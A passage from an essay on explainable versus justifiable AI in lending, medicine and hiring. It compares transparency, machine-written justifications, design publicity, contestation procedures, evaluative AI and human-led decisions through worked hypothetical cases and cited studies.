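They also argue that only the banker's procedure has to be fair, not the algorithm's. Suppose a banker refuses everyone below 700, and it later turns out that the algorithm used 710 for Indian applicants. If no Indian applicant had scored between 700 and 710, they would still call the decisions fair. If one with 705 had applied, the second model would have had to give as the reason for refusal either the true score, which passes the banker's rule, or a false one, which the file contradicts. This is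 right as long as the banker knows the rule and checks every recommendation against it. But a banker who does that hardly needs the recommendation, and banks buy black boxes mainly for cases where nobody has such a simple rule.

### Planning and challenging decisions

People also want to know how a system decides so that they can get a better result next time. The two philosophers answer that this knowledge may be useless. Sam can't stop being Black, and he is borrowing because he needs money, so he can't quickly earn enough to make up for the penalty. If the bank uses Justifiable AI, he only has to meet reasonable standards, because the banker will see when there is no good reason to refuse him. The philosophers accept that the stated reason may not identify what would change the algorithm's output, but argue that only the banker's decision affects Sam.

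This falls short in their own example. They regard both 660 and 720 as reasonable thresholds, so Sam, whose score is 680, can't tell from reasonableness alone whether this bank will lend to him. He needs to know which threshold it uses. The reply holds for a bank that publishes its rule and whose staff overrule the algorithm when it departs from that rule, but not for one whose loan officers always follow the score.

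The argument about challenging decisions is more radical. Whether a decision is right depends on the person's situation and the available evidence, and how the algorithm reached it normally changes neither. Dave's program recommended palliative care partly because of his ethnic group, but palliative care still suits him, so he has nothing to complain about. Learning about the ethnic group would be irrelevant to any challenge if it left his priorities unchanged, and if it changed them, the change would be as arbitrary as one based on a coin toss.

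Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, also doubt that a patient's challenge will often depend on how a system works. They list questions that patients might reasonably ask, such as which alternatives the doctor considered, why she followed the AI's advice, where the AI got its information, whether it is racially biased and whether its developer has a conflict of interest. Most of these have little to do with how the model calculates. A patient who contests a diagnosis usually believes that something went wrong in her own case, and she may need a second opinion more than an explanation.

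But Ploug and Holm also describe a patient who is told that the system relies on a certain feature and knows she never had the test that would provide it. The argument about Dave leaves out this possibility. Information about how a system works can matter even if it changes no one's priorities, because it can show that a decision rests on a mistake. Suppose a lender's black box attributes a stranger's unpaid debt to an applicant, and the second model gives her modest income as the reason for the refusal. That reason is true and sensible, but she will never learn about the debt.

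Kolarova and Schmude (2025) take a more moderate position in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*. They argue that to contest a decision, people need the decision's rationale as well as transparency about the system. This fits the applicant's case better than the claim that she needs only a rationale.

### Trust

On many philosophical accounts, only a moral agent can be trustworthy, and transparency doesn't turn an AI system into one. On other accounts, a system is trustworthy if it reliably does its job, and the two philosophers say transparency doesn't make it more reliable. But they think justifiability makes the final decisions more reliable, because an argument for a wrong recommendation must contain a mistake of fact or reasoning, which an expert user may notice.

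Another argument for justifiability is that it lets the user take responsibility. People will trust a mechanic who refunds customers when a repair fails more than an equally reliable one who doesn't. Similarly, a doctor who has assessed the reasons for a recommendation can answer for following it.

The point about responsibility is good, since Bob can hardly be held responsible for a recommendation he had no way to assess. The point about mistakes is weaker, because a true statement can support a wrong answer, as the harmless mole's asymmetry did in the skin experiment. The philosophers also count failing to draw the right inferences as a mistake, but omissions in an argument are much harder to notice than false statements.

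They also address only whether transparency gives people more reason to trust a system. Babic and colleagues point out that understanding a system can be enough to make someone distrust it, as with the organ queue that penalised drivers of red sports cars. A second model that gave every patient a sensible medical reason for their place in the queue would have hidden the penalty.

### Finding faults and hidden discrimination

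The four purposes don't include repairing a model. Suppose a second model had written a medical justification for each output of the Mount Sinai model, which relied on traces of one X-ray machine. Most of the justifications would have been sound, since most of the outputs at that hospital were right. Doctors would have had no warning that the model would do badly elsewhere. Tests at another hospital could have revealed the failure, but the developers would still have needed to find the cause before they could repair the model.

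In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) is sceptical about explaining recommendations to decision-makers but expects explainable AI to remain useful for verification, regulation and scientific discovery.

Justifications can also disguise discrimination. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, imagine a company whose software rejects every job applicant from outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company explains that it hires local people to support the local economy and strengthen community ties. This reason sounds respectable, and because the company applies the rule to everyone, an auditor who checked only for consistency would find nothing wrong. But the rule keeps out people from poorer and more ethnically diverse areas, which may be its real purpose.

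Opening the model wouldn't reveal that purpose either, because it would show only that the model uses addresses, which the company already admits. An auditor would have to compare the results for different groups and ask who chose the rule and why. The model's workings matter if the company cites something else, such as experience, and doesn't mention addresses. The auditor could then change the address on a rejected application and run the software again.

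The claim that justifiability replaces transparency therefore fails for developers and auditors. It is much more plausible for a patient choosing a treatment, who won't repair the model and has a doctor to check the medical facts.

### Justifications written by people

Babic and colleagues also prefer justifications to explanations, but they want people to write the justifications. Their proposal differs from Justifiable AI on that point, although Savulescu is an author of both. Babic and colleagues say people should justify how using a system distributes expected benefits and harms.

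They give the example of a flu outbreak in which the rule is to treat the sickest patients. A justification has to show that doctors did treat the sickest and had a good measure of sickness. Suppose Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The rule may still justify this result if the white patients are sicker overall, but it may not if the measure more often misses illness in Black patients. Someone has to examine the measure to find out which is true, so even this kind of justification depends on some knowledge of how the system works.

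Babic and colleagues doubt that software should do the moral reasoning, at least for now. The facts in a model's training data can't determine which ethical principle should take priority. Software might be used to find out what most people believe, as in the Moral Machine project, which asked the public whom a self-driving car should save. But a majority can be wrong, and slavery would have been wrong even if everyone had supported it.

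This is a serious objection to letting a language model decide who deserves a kidney. It has less force when Alice uses a model to work out what follows if comfort matters more to her than time, because she supplies the value herself.

Written justifications take people's time, and Babic and colleagues would not demand them everywhere. They see no need to justify each prediction in automated share trading, but think people may have a right to a justification when an institution distributes something scarce, such as medical care. In cases between these two, people could apply for a justification, much as they can appeal against a court's decision. Babic and colleagues admit that people can write false justifications too, but a hospital that has to state its rule gives critics something specific to challenge.

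### Publishing what a system is for

Loi and colleagues propose that organisations disclose a system's design instead of its inner workings, a policy they call design publicity. The organisation would state the system's goals and explain how developers turned them into quantities that a computer can optimise. It would also report how well the system meets those goals in tests, and show that it applies the same system to everyone.

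In their example, a stadium uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The vendor trains the system for accuracy, which counts turning away an innocent fan and admitting a terrorist as equally bad. Suppose 50,000 people come to a match and one of them is a terrorist. A system that admits everybody makes one error. A system that stops the terrorist and 20 innocent fans makes 20 errors, so it scores worse. Security experts could object to this standard as soon as the vendor disclosed it, without seeing any code. The same kind of disclosure would have shown that the American health score predicted spending, not illness.

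Loi and colleagues accept that a well-designed system will still be wrong about some people, because nobody has the information needed for perfect predictions. They argue that its decisions can still be justified, like those of a just institution that applies its rules consistently. They imagine a hospital that allots scarce life-saving treatment at random but makes an exception for the head physician's son. An exception for him alone would deny the other patients equal respect, and if everyone could have an exception, the system would no longer serve its purpose.

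This reasoning suits loans and organ queues better than Alice's choice. No other patient loses out if she rejects the recommendation, and the chemotherapy tool is wrong for some patients precisely because it applies one standard to people with different values. Another gap, according to Buijsman, is that such disclosures help people object to a system as a whole but not to the reasoning in their own case. Susan would have had this difficulty with Dave. She could have learned from a good test record that the program was usually right, but not whether she or the program had made the mistake this time.

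### Procedures for contesting decisions

A person given a good reason to object to a decision also needs someone who will hear the objection. Alfrink and colleagues define contestable AI as AI that is open to human intervention throughout its life, including its design. According to *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), EU laws such as the GDPR can be read as providing for explanations so that people can contest decisions, but they contain no guidelines for turning this into system requirements.

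Henin and Le Métayer have proposed Algocate, a scheme that lets people question a decision system and receive answers tailored to them. As Tajouri and colleagues describe it, an explanation in this scheme describes the system, while a justification must appeal to a standard outside it, such as a law or an ethical norm. For example, a lender might justify refusing a loan by citing a credit policy that forbids lending to anyone whose debts exceed 45% of income. If the applicant replies that her new permanent job has raised her income, the lender has to defend applying the rule to her.

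The scheme also lets people propose a different line between approval and refusal and test it against the system's. Buijsman objects that nobody knows where an opaque system's line is, so it is hard to say how the proposed line differs or why it would be better.

Past cases can sometimes be used to avoid this problem. Suppose an applicant missed payments only during an illness, and the bank has records of 200 earlier borrowers like her, of whom 12 (6%) failed to repay. If the bank normally accepts a risk of up to 8%, she has a good argument for an exception for people like her, whatever the model's cutoff. But the bank can check the failure rate only if it has lent to such people and recorded their illnesses.

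Tajouri and colleagues reject Henin and Le Métayer's view that a justification needs an outside norm. They think it should offer reasons that the person can accept after an exchange of arguments, even if the decision goes against her. But their own hiring example shows that a company may choose its reasons because they are acceptable rather than true. An outside norm at least gives the applicant a standard that the company didn't invent for her case.

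### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller would often drop the recommendation. He compares two friends who both have excellent judgment. Bluster always announces an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what you propose to do, then gives you evidence for and against it. When an audience of more than 100 people had to choose between them during a talk, only three preferred Bluster.

Miller uses the term "evaluative AI" for a tool that behaves like Prudence. His prototype for skin lesions starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three most likely, and the doctor chooses which to explore. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the evidence in favour includes the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding. The evidence against includes its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour.

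The idea has some support from research on how experts think. Miller cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Trainees who quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

Miller expects evaluative AI to demand more mental effort than a recommendation, which may make users like it less. They may also ignore the evidence, as many have ignored explanations. He recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore their options. The tool still influences them through the options it highlights, so a doctor might overlook a correct diagnosis that it had filtered out.

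A more important limit for Alice, which Miller concedes, is that evaluative AI doesn't help people determine how much the possible outcomes matter to those affected. But it would correct one weakness of Justifiable AI, which gives reasons only for the treatment the black box recommended.

### Keeping AI away from the final decision

Buijsman accepts opaque AI but wants it used in roles that leave people able to explain the decision themselves. He worries that people who merely check an AI's answers stop paying attention. In one experiment he reviews, Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with AI help. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse overall than those whose AI was 75% accurate.

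Buijsman describes several better arrangements. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues described a tool for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It suggests hypotheses and the tests that would most reduce the doctor's uncertainty. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the AI. In a 2023 Swedish study of breast screening, one radiologist and an AI system examined the images independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either found signs of possible cancer, the woman went for further tests. This saved a lot of work and detected cancer more often.

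In another example, a health insurer's AI automatically pays claims that score high enough and sends the rest to an employee, who decides without the AI's help. Anyone whose claim is rejected can therefore get an explanation from the employee who made the decision.

The insurer's arrangement works well for explaining individual decisions but can hide unequal treatment. Suppose employees reject 20% of the claims they examine. If the AI sends them half of the claims from one district and a quarter of those from another, the rejection rates will be 10% and 5%, even if an employee can give a good reason for every rejection. To discover this, someone would have to compare how the AI sorts claims from the two districts.

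### What one patient would hear

The differences are clearest for the patient whom the chemotherapy tool advised wrongly. She would live about 10 months without chemotherapy and 16 with it. On a scale where 1 is full health, she rates a month without chemotherapy at 0.8 and a month on it at 0.7. The tool recommends palliative care because her predicted gain is below 8 months. The wording in the table is invented.

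| Approach | What she might hear | What she or her doctor must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The tool predicts a gain of 6 months, mainly because your tumour has spread. It recommends chemotherapy only from 8 months. | Decide whether 8 months is the right threshold for her |
| Justifiable AI | Palliative care is better for you if avoiding nausea and tiredness matters more than six extra months. | Notice that the condition doesn't hold for her |
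| Human-made justification (Babic and colleagues) | We set the threshold at 8 months because we judged that the harm of treatment usually outweighs a smaller gain. | Ask whether her case is a usual one |
| Design publicity (Loi and colleagues) | The tool aims for the most quality-adjusted life-years and assumes that a month without chemotherapy is worth 0.8 and a month on it about 0.44. These are its error rates for each group of patients. | Compare 0.44 with her own rating of a month on chemotherapy |
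| Contestation (Henin and Le Métayer) | The threshold comes from our treatment guideline. You can argue that it shouldn't apply to you, or propose another. | Make the objection and get an answer |
| Evaluative AI (Miller) | You are considering chemotherapy. For it: six more months. Against it: nausea and tiredness. You can examine palliative care in the same way. | Weigh the evidence by her own values |
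| AI in a supporting role (Buijsman) | One more test would show how well you could tolerate chemotherapy. Your doctor will discuss the result with you. | Make the whole decision |

Design publicity works well here, although it was intended for society rather than the individual patient. Once she sees 0.44 beside her own 0.7, she knows that the recommendation wasn't made for someone like her. But the hospital could disclose this figure only if someone had worked it out from the threshold. With a gain of 8 months, 18 months on chemotherapy must be worth as much as 10 months at 0.8, so each month on chemotherapy is worth 8/18, or about 0.44. Justifiable AI can lead her to the same conclusion without numbers, provided she speaks up when the argument doesn't fit her. Many patients would find this easier.

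### Good arguments for wrong answers

A language model can give reasons for a recommendation even when the recommendation is wrong, and the experiments showed that fluent reasons can lead people to accept wrong answers. The two philosophers who want to replace transparency with justifiability acknowledge this risk and give three replies.

A sound justification gives people a real reason to accept a recommendation, even if they sometimes mistake a bogus justification for a sound one. But that doesn't help a patient who can't tell whether the justification she is reading is sound.

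They add that developers can make a system reliable as well as justifiable, so that it produces fewer wrong answers and fewer arguments for them. In 1,000 cases, a system that is right 99% of the time will produce 10 arguments for wrong answers, while one that is right 80% of the time will produce 200. But users who rarely see a bad argument may stop looking for them, as the recruiters with the better AI seem to have done, and then a larger share of the 10 would persuade them.

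Their most interesting reply is that people are even worse at producing a sound argument than at finding errors in someone else's, because they can't see what they have overlooked. Scientists review each other's papers for this reason. Susan checked her reasoning about Dave twice and found nothing wrong with it, so an argument that mentioned food could have helped her, even if it came from a fallible machine.

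The comparison with peer review fits Susan, who knows oncology and had already formed a view. A patient often has neither advantage. Reviewers also look for weaknesses in a paper, whereas the second model's task is to defend the recommendation. Developers could instead have the second model write the best case for each treatment without knowing what the black box had recommended. A much stronger case for chemotherapy would then give the doctor a reason to question a recommendation of palliative care.

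Developers can also make reasons easier to check. Buijsman cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in 2023 and de Jong and colleagues in 2025 in which people given explanations designed for this purpose followed wrong answers less often and made better decisions overall. De Jong and colleagues gave only partial explanations, to make people think for themselves. Alice could complete a partial argument about her own wishes, but she would still need Bob to check its assumptions about chemotherapy.
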